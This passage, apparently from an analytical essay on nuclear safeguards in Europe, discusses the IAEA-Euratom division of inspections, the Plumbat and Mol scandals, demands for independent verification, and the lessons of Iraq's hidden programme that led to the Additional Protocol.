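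Much of the saving came from ending inspections that the IAEA's own criteria had never required. At the German uranium factory, the IAEA cut its visits to roughly the number the criteria demanded and sent one inspector to each visit between the annual inventories. Thorstensen and Chitumbo insist that the IAEA still did everything it needed to reach its own conclusion. Their figures are good evidence that the old regimes wasted inspectors' time, but weaker evidence that the IAEA could safely have accepted Euratom's findings in place of its own work.

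Still, the freed inspection time was useful, and the IAEA used some of it for safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. The governments that paid for both inspectorates could also see the benefit. In Hansard (1993), the record of the British Parliament, a minister attached "particular importance" to rationalising the division of work between the two inspectorates.

### The uranium that vanished at sea

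The strongest objection to relying on Euratom is that its accounting has failed before. The best-known case began in March 1968, when a small West German chemical company, Asmara Chemie, agreed to buy 200 tons of uranium oxide from a Belgian mining firm, Société Générale des Minerais. Asmara had never bought uranium. The cargo was officially going to a company in Milan for processing, so it would stay inside the Community and need no export permission. Euratom's supply office approved the sale that October without investigating the buyer.

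According to TIME's *Uranium* (1977), the freighter Scheersberg A left Antwerp for Genoa on 17 November 1968 with 560 drums of yellowcake, a crude uranium concentrate, worth $3.7 million. It never reached Genoa, and when it docked at Iskenderun in Turkey on 2 December, the uranium was gone. TIME concluded that Israeli intelligence had organised the purchase to supply the reactor at Dimona, and that the West German government had agreed to let it pass as a private deal. Officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny this, and Israel denied responsibility. The affair is named after the word "Plumbat" stencilled on the drums.

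Euratom noticed the loss itself, but slowly. Its accounts showed a shipment out of Belgium but no matching receipt in Italy. According to Ozga, comparing shipments with receipts was one of the basic techniques of Euratom's system, so the system was designed to find this kind of gap. But the Milan company did not answer letters, Euratom's officials blamed the Italian post, and about seven months passed before they were sure the uranium was missing. Asmara then refused to name its client, and police inquiries led nowhere. At the end of 1969 the Commission closed the file and kept the matter secret. The public learned of it only in 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former lawyer for a US Senate committee, described it at a conference in Salzburg and Community officials confirmed it.

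Euratom's defenders can fairly say that the case is old, since it happened before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force and more than four years before the 1973 agreement. The 1976 regulation also has specific provisions for ore producers, carriers and intermediaries, the kinds of business through which the uranium passed. Yellowcake also needs much more processing before it can be used in a weapon, since someone has to refine it and then either enrich it or irradiate it in a reactor to make plutonium.

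A second measurement by the IAEA would almost certainly have missed the theft. An inspector weighing the drums on the quay at Antwerp would have found all the uranium there, because none was missing until the ship sailed. The fraud concerned the buyer's purpose and the ship's destination. Even under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA would have had little reason to be on the quay. Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or enrichment. Euratom has to tell the IAEA about exports of cruder material, but a cargo declared for Italy would not have counted as an export.

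Someone might have caught the theft in time by asking why a small chemical firm wanted 200 tons of uranium, or by telephoning Milan in December. Euratom was better placed than the IAEA to do both, and in that sense Plumbat is an argument for a more alert Euratom.

The secrecy afterwards is much harder to defend. Euratom discovered that uranium had disappeared, probably to a country trying to build a bomb, and told the public nothing for more than seven years. Better measurement by either inspectorate would not have prevented this secrecy. If the IAEA relies on Euratom's findings, it also relies on Euratom to report findings that embarrass the Commission or a member government, which the Commission chose not to do in 1969.

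### The waste drums at Mol

When the second scandal broke, both inspectorates were already working in the plants. Transnuklear, a West German transport company, took low-level radioactive waste from German power stations to the nuclear research centre at Mol in Belgium. The centre burned the waste, compressed it or set it in concrete, and Transnuklear brought it back. *A Nuclear Watergate* (1988), by the Canadian peace organisation Science for Peace, describes how the affair grew. On 8 April 1987 Nukem, the nuclear company that owned two-thirds of Transnuklear, told prosecutors in the state of Hesse that it had found evidence of bribery and embezzlement. The sums eventually reached about 21 million marks, or $11.6 million.

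In December 1987 the scandal shifted from money to nuclear material. On 17 December prosecutors announced that 321 drums had gone illegally from Belgium to storage sites in West Germany. By 15 January 1988 the count had risen to 2,438. The drums were meant only for low-level waste, but some contained plutonium and cobalt-60. On 14 January the Hesse government said it had leads suggesting that Nukem had helped ship weapons-grade uranium from Mol to Pakistan or Libya through the port of Lübeck. The leads came mainly from the editor of an energy newsletter, who had no documents to prove them.

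In Belgium, two deputies proposed an inquiry and complained of unidentified waste drums of unknown origin inside the fence at Mol (Winkel and Geysels, *Voorstel tot oprichting van een commissie belast met het onderzoek*, 1988). The European Parliament appointed its own committee of inquiry on 20 January. The committee had 15 members and four months to report, and its remit included the Commission's safeguards duties (Hansard, *Nuclear Materials*, 1988). The European Parliament debated the committee's report on 5 July (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988).

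In its defence, the Commission said that no safeguarded material was missing. Nicolas Mosar, the energy commissioner, told the committee on 10 March that the Commission had reviewed its earlier checks at Mol and at Hanau, where Nukem was based, and had found no evidence of illegal exports. According to Mosar, the IAEA had reached the same conclusion (Hansard, 1988). In Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards* (1988), a British minister describes "exhaustive checks" by Euratom officials working with the IAEA, which found no significant diversion and no breach of safeguards.

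Officials also argued that the drums had never been their responsibility. Jon Jennekens, the head of IAEA safeguards, said that low-level waste was not under safeguards. Wilhelm Gmelin, Euratom's safeguards director, said the same of Euratom. He estimated that 200 milligrams of plutonium had got into the German waste at Mol, too dilute for anyone to recover for a weapon. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg is 40,000 times as much. But according to Hansard (1988), Gmelin's evidence to a committee of the West German parliament also cited three violations of the rule that material must go only to its declared use.

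Critics replied that unchecked waste drums would be a convenient way to smuggle out more valuable material. They also quoted David Fisher, a former IAEA official, who testified that safeguards might miss a significant diversion in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Science for Peace took this to mean that the European industry could not verify the location of all its weapons-grade material. That conclusion goes too far, because every statistical check would miss some diversions, and a miss rate is not evidence that a diversion took place.

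The Belgian inquiry is more useful on the records. Ducarme and Van Rompaey reported organised fraud at Mol, but also that the book inventories of plutonium and other fissile material had always been correct. They found no evidence that any Belgian organisation had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they added that the checks, as designed, could not clearly prove there had been no breach, and cited the IAEA's own safeguards report for 1986. Their committee had only three months and could not hear every witness, so even its favourable findings are provisional.

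The findings of the Commission's own investigation sound too reassuring, given that more than 2,000 drums were shipped illegally. According to Hansard (1988), a British minister who had been told the result before publication said in June that the investigation had found management failures at Mol but no serious irregularities in the shipment of waste.

Neither inspectorate had uncovered the affair. Nukem reported the bribery, and prosecutors pursued the drums. A second measurement of the plutonium that Euratom already tracked would have confirmed accounts that, as far as anyone has shown, were correct. A radiation reading outside the drums probably wouldn't have raised suspicion either, because whoever falsified the labels had matched the contents to the radiation expected from German low-level waste. Nukem had found plutonium by sampling drums, and had refused some shipments from Mol because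 of it.

The audits of Nukem are worse for Euratom's defenders. They showed that between 1982 and 1985 the company had stored supposed low-level waste containing enough uranium-235 to count as nuclear fuel. Nukem diluted the material with depleted uranium to meet Mol's requirements and told no regulator about the storage or the dilution. Uranium of that quality belongs in the safeguards accounts. An inspector from either Euratom or the IAEA could have found it by sampling the drums before the dilution. The IAEA would have added something by opening drums that Euratom had not opened, but repeating Euratom's measurements on declared fuel would have missed the uranium.

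The affair also showed a benefit of having a second inspectorate that the count of person-days doesn't measure. When Mosar had to reassure a suspicious parliament, he cited the IAEA's agreement as well as the Commission's own checks. That agreement added to the Commission's assurance only because the IAEA had its own inspectors and measurements and did not simply accept Euratom's findings.

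## The case for the IAEA seeing for itself

Unlike the Commission, the IAEA answers to many governments that do not belong to Euratom and may not trust it. Howlett writes in *The IAEA-EURATOM Safeguards Relationship in Practice* (1990) that the central question between the two bodies since the treaty negotiations has been which should have primary responsibility for safeguards in Western Europe. Supporters of independent inspection think the IAEA must have that responsibility, however good Euratom's inspectors are.

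### Whom the conclusion has to convince

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Euratom's members are diverting plutonium together, with the Commission's help. Euratom would report that all was well whether or not they were diverting plutonium, so the rival's estimate stays at 5 per cent after reading the report, however accurate Euratom's measurements are.

Suppose IAEA inspectors make their own measurements, which would detect such a diversion half the time, and find nothing wrong. The rival can reasonably lower its estimate from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, or to about 0.5 per cent if the measurements would detect nine diversions in ten. An IAEA conclusion that only repeated Euratom's report would leave the estimate at 5 per cent.

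This example assumes the worst about Euratom. Its reports are worth more to a rival that fears only one dishonest government. But the Soviet bloc did fear the worst, and Euratom's side distrusted the Soviet bloc in much the same way. According to Ozga, the Euratom official Max Kohnstamm told American officials in June 1958 that IAEA inspection would bring neighbours whom neither he nor they trusted into the heart of Europe. Anyone who turns inspectors away because he distrusts his neighbours can hardly expect those neighbours to trust his own inspectors.

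Outsiders could also see Euratom lose a dispute with France over inspections. Euratom's treaty exempts material that a country is specially processing for defence. The Commission read this narrowly and asked to inspect every French nuclear installation except those making weapons. France replied that the exemption covered every stage of production for a weapon. In 1961 it bitterly opposed inspection of its military production, including the plutonium plant at Marcoule and the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, and it got its way. The dispute concerned a weapons programme that everyone knew about, so it is weak evidence that Euratom would have overlooked a secret one in West Germany. But it gave other countries reason to wonder how firmly the Commission would stand up to a large member.

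A later case in North Korea shows what the IAEA's own measurements can add. In 1992 the IAEA took samples at North Korean nuclear plants, and its analysis showed that the government had not declared all the plutonium it had made. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that the United States would almost certainly not have been able to visit those plants, whereas the IAEA could because governments generally don't see it as serving any one state's interests. Inspectors who had only read North Korea's accounts would have had much less reason to doubt them. North Korea had no regional inspectorate, however, so the case is not evidence about Euratom's honesty.

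### Cole's campaign and its sequel

Sterling Cole had argued for independent inspection when the IAEA was less than a year old. In May 1958 he wrote to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and to President Eisenhower, objecting to the agreement that would let Euratom check American uranium by itself. Cole called this self-inspection and said it undermined the IAEA's core mission. He warned that other regions would want the same privilege, and that a "Latinatom" might be next. According to Ozga, Cole complained that the United States sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

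"Self-inspection" was a slightly unfair term, because Euratom's inspectors worked for neither the plants nor the individual governments. But Cole was right about the grading of countries, and American negotiators shared some of his concern. Accepting Euratom's inspections meant giving up the principle that outsiders should control what became of American exports, and the negotiators feared that Japan and others would ask for similar terms. They agreed because they were convinced Euratom would break off the talks rather than let either the United States or the IAEA inspect.

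The loosely worded promise about the IAEA was an attempt to ease this conflict. Kratzer, in *IAEA Safeguards*, calls the wording hortatory and says it entered the agreement shortly before adoption. The promise achieved little. Euratom was supposed to consult the United States about the IAEA taking over safeguards on their joint programme, but according to Ozga it never started the consultations needed for this.

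The Americans had also kept some means of checking Euratom. The agreement provided for frequent consultation and reciprocal visits, meant to give assurance that Euratom's system worked. Euratom tried to confine the American evaluation to Euratom's own headquarters. Atomic Energy Commission officials could examine its methods, but Euratom would not show them the records or inspection reports. It also refused to let them visit the plants to compare the material there with the books, because it regarded such visits as infringing its sovereignty. By 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that the United States could not evaluate how effective Euratom's safeguards were.

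This seems better evidence for independent inspection than any Soviet complaint. The United States had sponsored Euratom, supplied its fuel and wanted it to succeed. Its diplomats had assured the United Nations in 1966 that Euratom's safeguards were as good as the IAEA's. Yet after nine years, even with a written right to check, it still could not tell whether the system worked, so a hostile government without that right had no chance of doing so.

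### Japan and the Latin American inspectorate

Japan asked for the same treatment as Euratom, as the American negotiators had feared. *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (The Japan Times, 2012) describes declassified diplomatic papers from the years before Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1969 Japan first argued for equality with the nuclear-weapon states, which did not have to accept IAEA inspections. The United States strongly resisted this, so Japan sought equality with Euratom instead.

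Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970 and said that its safeguards terms must not be substantially worse than other countries', especially those of the Euratom countries. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal record by Japan's foreign ministry, explains how Japan pursued this. Opening formal negotiations with the IAEA would have started the treaty's 18-month deadline for bringing an agreement into force. Japan therefore held what it called preliminary negotiations, with the IAEA's consent, and put off ratification until it could see the terms. In November 1973 the two sides agreed in principle that the IAEA would inspect Japan by the same method and with the same workload as Euratom, provided that Japan organised its own accounting system.

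The IAEA published its final agreement with Japan as *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978). The agreement took effect in December 1977 and, like Euratom's, has a Protocol that forms an integral part of it. In the preamble, Japan says it is ready to control all its nuclear activities through a national system with its own inspectors and sanctions, and both sides say they want to avoid unnecessary duplication. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center now lists safeguards inspections and sample analysis among its tasks.

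Cole's warning about precedent largely came true in Japan's case. Unlike Euratom's members, Japan had no inspectors from neighbouring countries watching its plants, but it could point to Euratom and threaten to stay out of the treaty. However, Japan did not obtain the right to inspect itself without the IAEA. Euratom's members had accepted IAEA verification by 1973, so equality with Euratom meant accepting it too.

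The other test comes from the region Cole had named. In 1991, 33 years later, Argentina and Brazil created a two-country "Latinatom", the Argentine-Brazilian Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. But in the same year the two countries and ABACC concluded an agreement with the IAEA that placed all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that this would add more than $2 million a year to the IAEA's costs, about 3 per cent of its 1994 safeguards budget of $68.6 million. The agreement would have added almost nothing to those costs if ABACC's inspections had replaced the IAEA's.

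The 1973 settlement spread as a precedent. Under it, a regional or national inspectorate does much of the work and the IAEA verifies it. Cole had feared that the 1958 arrangement, which left the IAEA out, would spread. His argument is a good reason never to exempt a region from IAEA inspection, but a weaker reason to object to shared inspection. Still, Japan's success suggests that if the IAEA grants one party a reduction, others will soon ask for the same.

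The demand for equality has also come from several directions. In the 1950s Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration, used it to argue against inspection, calling it intolerable for outsiders to control Europe while the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union escaped. In November 1972 the United States took up with the IAEA President Johnson's old offer to accept inspections, on the premise that Japan and West Germany would undergo equivalent ones. More recent complaints have mostly targeted the nuclear-weapon states. According to the disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace, non-aligned countries demanded at a treaty meeting in 2023 that those states accept full IAEA safeguards.

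### Partnership without delegation

In June 1992, two months after he signed the New Partnership Approach, Hans Blix told the IAEA's Board of Governors that he assumed the agency's members would accept a genuine partnership, but not anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The partnership had to be equal, and it had to guarantee the IAEA access to all the information it needed to draw independent conclusions and be sure enough of them to meet its own safeguards goals.

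Blix was describing what IAEA members would tolerate as well as what inspectors needed. He thought the other members would object if the IAEA delegated its tasks to Euratom, and their confidence was the reason for having the IAEA in Europe. He did not suggest that Euratom was incompetent.

The arrangements for ordinary power reactors show how far the IAEA relied on Euratom in practice. Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe a yearly programme for each of the 40 that used uranium fuel without recycled plutonium, with one full inventory check, three quarterly inspections and extra visits when spent fuel left the site. A single inspector from either body could carry out a quarterly inspection. Euratom's inspector could install and remove the sealed camera units, which carried devices to show where they had been. Staff from both bodies then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

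Under Blix's rule, a Euratom inspector could change the IAEA's cameras, but Euratom could not review its own recordings on the same visit and write to the IAEA that all was well. The IAEA also could not use Euratom's reliability as a reason to drop a check that its criteria required. At the uranium fuel factories, the IAEA agreed to a maximum of five routine interim inspections a year, and only if the two bodies planned them to meet the IAEA's requirements.

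The condition about information is harder to reconcile with the 1973 agreement. When a Euratom inspector does a job alone, the Protocol entitles the IAEA to the finished report but not to the notes behind it. If those notes are necessary information, as they surely would be for a disputed measurement, the partnership had to give the IAEA more information than the Protocol does.

Blix's rule also offers a way to answer the next region that asks for Europe's terms. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought that parts of the approach could be used elsewhere, as long as there were technical capabilities that the IAEA could use while keeping its conclusions independent. That is a better test than whether a region deserves trust, because inspectors can examine laboratories and instruments, while judging trust would bring back the grading of countries that Cole complained about.

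### What American reviewers said about Euratom

Two American reviews of the IAEA appeared soon after the new approach began, but they barely address whether it left the IAEA independent. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made eight recommendations to the State Department. These concern the IAEA's powers, its budget and the management of American assistance, and none mentions Euratom. GAO's main finding was that the IAEA could not ensure compliance with safeguards because its authority to inspect was limited.

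The Office of Technology Assessment said slightly more in 1995, although its index lists only three pages for Euratom. It credited closer collaboration with a 50 per cent cut in the IAEA's inspection spending in the Euratom countries. It added that the two bodies intended to reduce redundant inspections while the IAEA kept its ability to make independent assessments. The office thus reported the approach's savings and its designers' intentions to Congress, but did not evaluate the approach.

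GAO's later work did not fill the gap. A letter from GAO (1996) on a proposed cooperation agreement between the United States and Euratom focused on the tracking and physical security of nuclear material. It found that the Energy Department's system had significant limits in tracking material abroad, so the American government still lacked a good independent check of its own. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), GAO listed closer cooperation with Euratom and ABACC among the measures for strengthening safeguards. American officials told GAO that replacing proven inspections with untested methods would be unwise, but they were talking about new safeguards techniques, not Euratom.

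The reviewers' near silence lends little support to either side. Congress was worried about Iraq and North Korea, and nobody expected the next secret programme to be at Euratom's plants. The reviewers do not seem to have been looking for weaknesses in Europe, though an advocate of reliance could still argue that a serious one would have drawn some criticism.

### The objections about cost and politics

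Independence does take effort, and the IAEA had little to spare. Its member governments had held its budget almost flat since 1985, while the number of plants it had to inspect grew. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it spent 46 per cent of its safeguards budget on Germany, Japan and Canada, which most observers did not consider proliferation risks. Several proposals would have moved some of that effort to countries that caused more concern.

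Drawing up a list of worrying countries would be difficult. The IAEA's Statute forbids it to discriminate between member states, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that it could rank them by trustworthiness without appearing political. The Office also warned that if the IAEA relaxed its checks in a country with large plutonium or enrichment plants, and a government that wanted nuclear weapons later came to power there, inspectors might find it very hard to re-establish strict safeguards. But it thought such a government would probably leave the treaty and build a large arsenal openly, since diverting one bomb's worth a year from inspected plants would be slow and risky. The fear of a sudden change of government is therefore not enough on its own to justify heavy inspection in Germany, and equal treatment and the confidence of other countries are better reasons for it.

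The governments that complained about cost had also partly chosen the shortage of money. Washington wanted the IAEA's budget to grow automatically when the agency took on new safeguards duties. Among the countries that refused were Euratom members Germany, Britain and France, and Japan, which had obtained similar inspection terms. The sums were small for such countries. In 1994 the United States paid $28.3 million towards IAEA safeguards, roughly one ten-thousandth of what it spent on national security and international relations. An inspectorate on a fixed budget still has to avoid waste, and the New Partnership Approach showed how much there had been. That is a reason to end duplicate inspections that serve no purpose while keeping the IAEA's own checks.

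The charge that distrust of Europe was political is largely true of the Soviet Union. In March 1957, for example, Moscow proposed a rival plan for nuclear cooperation across all of Europe, which according to Ozga would have let it see Western nuclear activities. However, a political motive for distrust does not invalidate the demand for verification, since governments that trust one another have little need of it. The American officials who could not evaluate Euratom in 1967 had no such motive. And Blix ruled out delegation in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved, so he can hardly have done it to calm Moscow's fears of a West German bomb.

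## What Iraq hid and how it changed the demand for independence

The IAEA and Euratom had spent two decades arguing about nuclear material known to both of them. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been trying to build a bomb mostly with material and plants that it had never declared. The IAEA had visited the country regularly but had given no warning in its reports.

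### From clean reports to a finding of non-compliance

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, about 20 miles south of Baghdad. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimates that these areas covered not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated about the rest for years, but the IAEA had no hard information. In Hansard (1991), a British minister says that the inspectors' reports had not indicated any significant diversion of safeguarded material, but that Iraq had got round the safeguards.

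After a coalition of states drove Iraq out of Kuwait, a UN Security Council resolution of 3 April 1991 set the terms for a ceasefire. Iraq had to declare any material and plants it could use for nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had to inspect them. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare. The IAEA questioned this, and on 27 April Iraq sent a list. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists, the IAEA already knew about all the nuclear material on the list. It included 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant at Al Qaim that made uranium concentrate, but left out every enrichment plant and weapons laboratory.

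A team of 35 arrived in May. Some looked for the reactor fuel that had been under safeguards before the war and, with help from Iraqi staff, soon found most of it. During the bombing, the Iraqis had moved the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. The other inspectors searched the bombed buildings, found them stripped of equipment, and saw signs that records had been burned. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, they noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

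Reconnaissance photographs then showed that the Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and their work pointed to electromagnetic isotope separation. This process sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235, which a bomb needs, follows a tighter curve than uranium-238, so separate pockets can collect the two. The discs were parts of the magnets. The United States had abandoned the method after the war, and few people expected anyone to revive it.

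In late June a second team went to look for the equipment. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of two military sites, but two inspectors climbed a water tower at one of the sites and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with magnets and other parts. By early July the team had concluded that Iraq had a secret electromagnetic enrichment programme.

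On 7 July Iraq admitted this, along with work on three other enrichment methods. Thorne reports that the new declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported, including imports from Niger and Portugal. But Iraq had properly declared the uranium concentrate it bought from those two countries, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written largely at an American national laboratory.

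The IAEA's Board of Governors found on 18 July that Iraq had not complied with its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the Board reported this to the Security Council. It was the first safeguards violation reported to the Council. Iraq still admitted things only when inspectors exposed them, and denied until October having done any work on weapons design.

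### The plants nobody had declared

Most of the programme's large plants were far from Tuwaitha. They included a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira, electromagnetic enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, two centrifuge sites and a weapons centre at Al Atheer. The IAEA had never inspected any of them.

Some of this secrecy was legal. Uranium concentrate is too impure for full safeguards, so Iraq did not have to report the more than 100 tons it produced at Al Qaim. It broke its agreement when it purified this material at Al Jesira without telling anyone. A country also did not have to send the IAEA a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a plant that took four years to build could lawfully stay secret for three and a half. Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and one of the centrifuge sites had not received nuclear material when the war began. Foreign governments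 had no duty to tell the IAEA about the specialised equipment their companies had sold Iraq for the programme.

The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it needed grounds to do so, and other governments did not provide any. In the year before the war, several of them were tracking and blocking Iraq's purchases of centrifuge parts without giving the IAEA the evidence. At least one also suspected Tarmiya. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have justified a special inspection. The suspicion was also partly wrong, since the first team went there looking for centrifuges, which the site did not have.

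Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames the whole international community for assuming that states would comply with the treaty they had signed. As head of the IAEA's Iraq office, he had an interest in spreading the blame. But the governments on the IAEA's Board had approved the narrow rules, and some of them knew more about Iraq than the inspectors did.

### The work next door to the inspectors

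Tuwaitha was more embarrassing, because inspectors had visited it twice a year. Iraqi scientists used buildings the inspectors never entered to convert uranium, test electromagnetic separators and work on a neutron initiator, the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to strategic points, which were places inside declared facilities that the IAEA and Iraq had agreed on.

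An article published by the Middle East Policy Council cites Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who defected, as saying that guides led the inspectors along fixed routes that avoided the secret buildings, and that staff rehearsed answers to possible questions for days beforehand. An Iraqi physicist had also worked as an IAEA inspector, which helped Iraq learn how inspections were done. The IAEA discovered many of the buildings only when it received aerial photographs after the war.

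Iraq also misused a reactor that was on the inspectors' list. It secretly made several kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiated it in the reactor and separated plutonium from irradiated fuel in a laboratory at Tuwaitha. It obtained only about five grams, far below the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg. Inspectors could have counted the declared fuel and found every piece in place, because the secret fuel was never in the accounts. Measuring the declared fuel more accurately would not have helped, but cameras or surprise visits might have caught someone loading the secret fuel.

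### The plan to seize safeguarded uranium

Iraq also intended to cheat on its declared material. The Middle East Policy Council article describes a crash programme that began after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq held almost 14 kg of fresh highly enriched uranium from Russia and about 12 kg from France, most of it only lightly irradiated. The total was close to the 25 kg of highly enriched uranium that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. Iraq planned to wait for the routine inspection of November 1990, then take the fuel, enrich some of it further and turn it into metal for a bomb by April 1991. The bombing stopped the work, and Iraq did not give the IAEA details of its attempt to recover the uranium until 1995.

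The timing was probably deliberate. Inspections took place twice a year, so the next would have been due in about May, a month after the metal was supposed to be ready. The November inspection could have been accurate and still given no warning. American intelligence estimated at the time that Iraq would need six months to a year to build a crude device from such a supply, so even an inspection in May might have come too late to prevent a bomb.

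This part of the Iraqi case supports frequent routine inspection. Who inspects matters less, provided the inspector is honest and reports a loss at once. For material that a state can turn into a weapon in months, the interval between checks may matter more than the precision of each check.

### Correct but incomplete

After Iraq, officials distinguished between whether a declaration was correct, meaning everything on it was true, and whether it was complete, meaning nothing was missing. The material on Iraq's list of 27 April was there, as far as the first inspectors could tell, but the list omitted most of the programme.

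The IAEA's duty under the standard safeguards agreement had always covered undeclared as well as declared material. But the detailed procedures dealt almost entirely with declared material, and Rosenthal and colleagues write that the IAEA had paid essentially no attention to undeclared material.

Inspectors need evidence from outside the accounts to judge whether the accounts are complete. An inspector who weighs every gram of plutonium on a list with his own instruments still depends on whoever wrote the list. The older argument for independence was about who should measure the listed material. Iraq showed that the IAEA also needed its own way of finding out what material existed, and this applies to lists from Euratom as much as to lists from Baghdad.

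In Iraq the IAEA tried several such methods for the first time. Inspectors wiped surfaces with cloths and had laboratories analyse single particles, which can reveal work with uranium or plutonium long after the equipment has gone. The IAEA also relied heavily on intelligence from governments, which led one team to the documents that proved the weapons work. Hans Blix told the Security Council and the Board that he needed all available information, including from third parties, to find undeclared activities.

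Intelligence makes the IAEA dependent on governments in another way, since they choose what to pass on and may have their own reasons for accusing a rival. Baute also warns that defectors can embellish or invent their stories, and that satellite pictures alone could not establish what Iraq was doing. The IAEA had stronger evidence in North Korea, where its own samples had already contradicted the government's account of its plutonium and given inspectors a reason to ask questions. American satellite images then directed them to two buildings that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste.

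### From the Board's decisions to the Additional Protocol

Blix sent the Board his first proposals in November 1991. On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could make special inspections to ensure that all nuclear material was under safeguards, though it expected them "only on rare occasions". Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, thinks the IAEA has in effect forfeited this right by not using it, with two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley, a former inspector in Iraq, attributes the IAEA's reluctance to the size of the crisis that a demand for access can cause.

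The Board's decision did not mention information from third parties, and two Euratom members complained. Germany said the Director General had the authority to use "all information available to him regardless of its source". Belgium agreed and had proposed wording of its own, which the Board left out. At least for special inspections, these two wanted the IAEA to look beyond what the inspected party told it, so Euratom's members were not simply defending the old system.

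The Board also asked countries to send in the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. It found it harder to agree on proposals to report more of the trade in nuclear material and equipment. France argued that events in Iraq might have been avoided if the IAEA had received reports on uranium concentrate. Several governments doubted that checking such reports would be worth the expense, and the Board settled for voluntary reporting.

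At the end of 1993 the IAEA's staff started Programme 93+2, which was to test further measures and produce proposals by early 1995. The programme soon raised the question of whether the IAEA, if it already had a duty to check completeness, also had the legal powers to do so. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the *Review*, describe the Board's debate in March 1995. Spain thought the Board could interpret the existing agreements in the light of their purpose and perhaps issue a declaration on what they meant. Egypt preferred a restrictive reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures going beyond the agreements needed an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state.

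The IAEA's staff took the cautious view that the agency could not decide alone what a safeguards agreement meant, because each agreement has at least two parties. They also wanted something more stable than voluntary permission, which a government could withdraw. In June 1995 they divided the programme into measures they could introduce at once, including environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited, and measures that needed a new agreement.

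That agreement is the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. A committee with representatives of 61 states negotiated the model text between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, notes that the protocol makes assurance about undeclared material and activities an explicit goal. The protocol's main provisions closely match the gaps Iraq had exploited.

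| What Iraq exploited | What changed | What remained outside |
|---|---|---|
| New plants could stay secret until 180 days before nuclear material arrived | From 1992, the Board asked for designs as soon as a country decided to build | A country that intends to cheat can still send nothing |
| Uranium concentrate was largely outside safeguards | The protocol covers material from the mine to the waste store | Concentrate does not get the full accounting that purer material does |
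| Inspectors could not enter other buildings at Tuwaitha | The protocol gives access to every building on a declared site | Access elsewhere depends on a question or an inconsistency |
| Suppliers did not report specialised equipment | The protocol requires reports on exports of listed items | The list omits items that also have non-nuclear uses, and nobody checks the exports systematically |

Baute believes that if inspectors had had these powers in 1991, they would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That seems right, since Iraq could no longer have restricted inspectors to a few rooms there. He is more cautious about the distant plants, where his argument depends on the IAEA combining the new declarations with published sources and tips from governments. The protocol would have made Al Jesira easier to find, but inspectors would still have needed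 a clue about where to look.

Iraq was also not the only origin of the protocol. Rockwood, who negotiated the text for the IAEA, says in *Model Additional Protocol* that its origins predated the Iraqi discovery, although most accounts begin there. European support was also hard to win. Rosenthal and colleagues cite the researcher Oliver Meier, who says that Germany was slow to support the protocol, partly on economic grounds, and changed its position only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. In 1992 the German government had wanted the IAEA to use more information about other countries, but it was less keen on new burdens for its own industry.

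The protocol binds only those who conclude one, so Euratom and its members had to accept it separately.

### What Iraq implies for inspection in Europe

Iraq is a poor argument against relying on Euratom, because Iraq had no regional inspectorate and the IAEA had done the inspecting itself. A body with Euratom's legal powers over companies might have learned more about Iraqi factories, or the government might have deceived it too.

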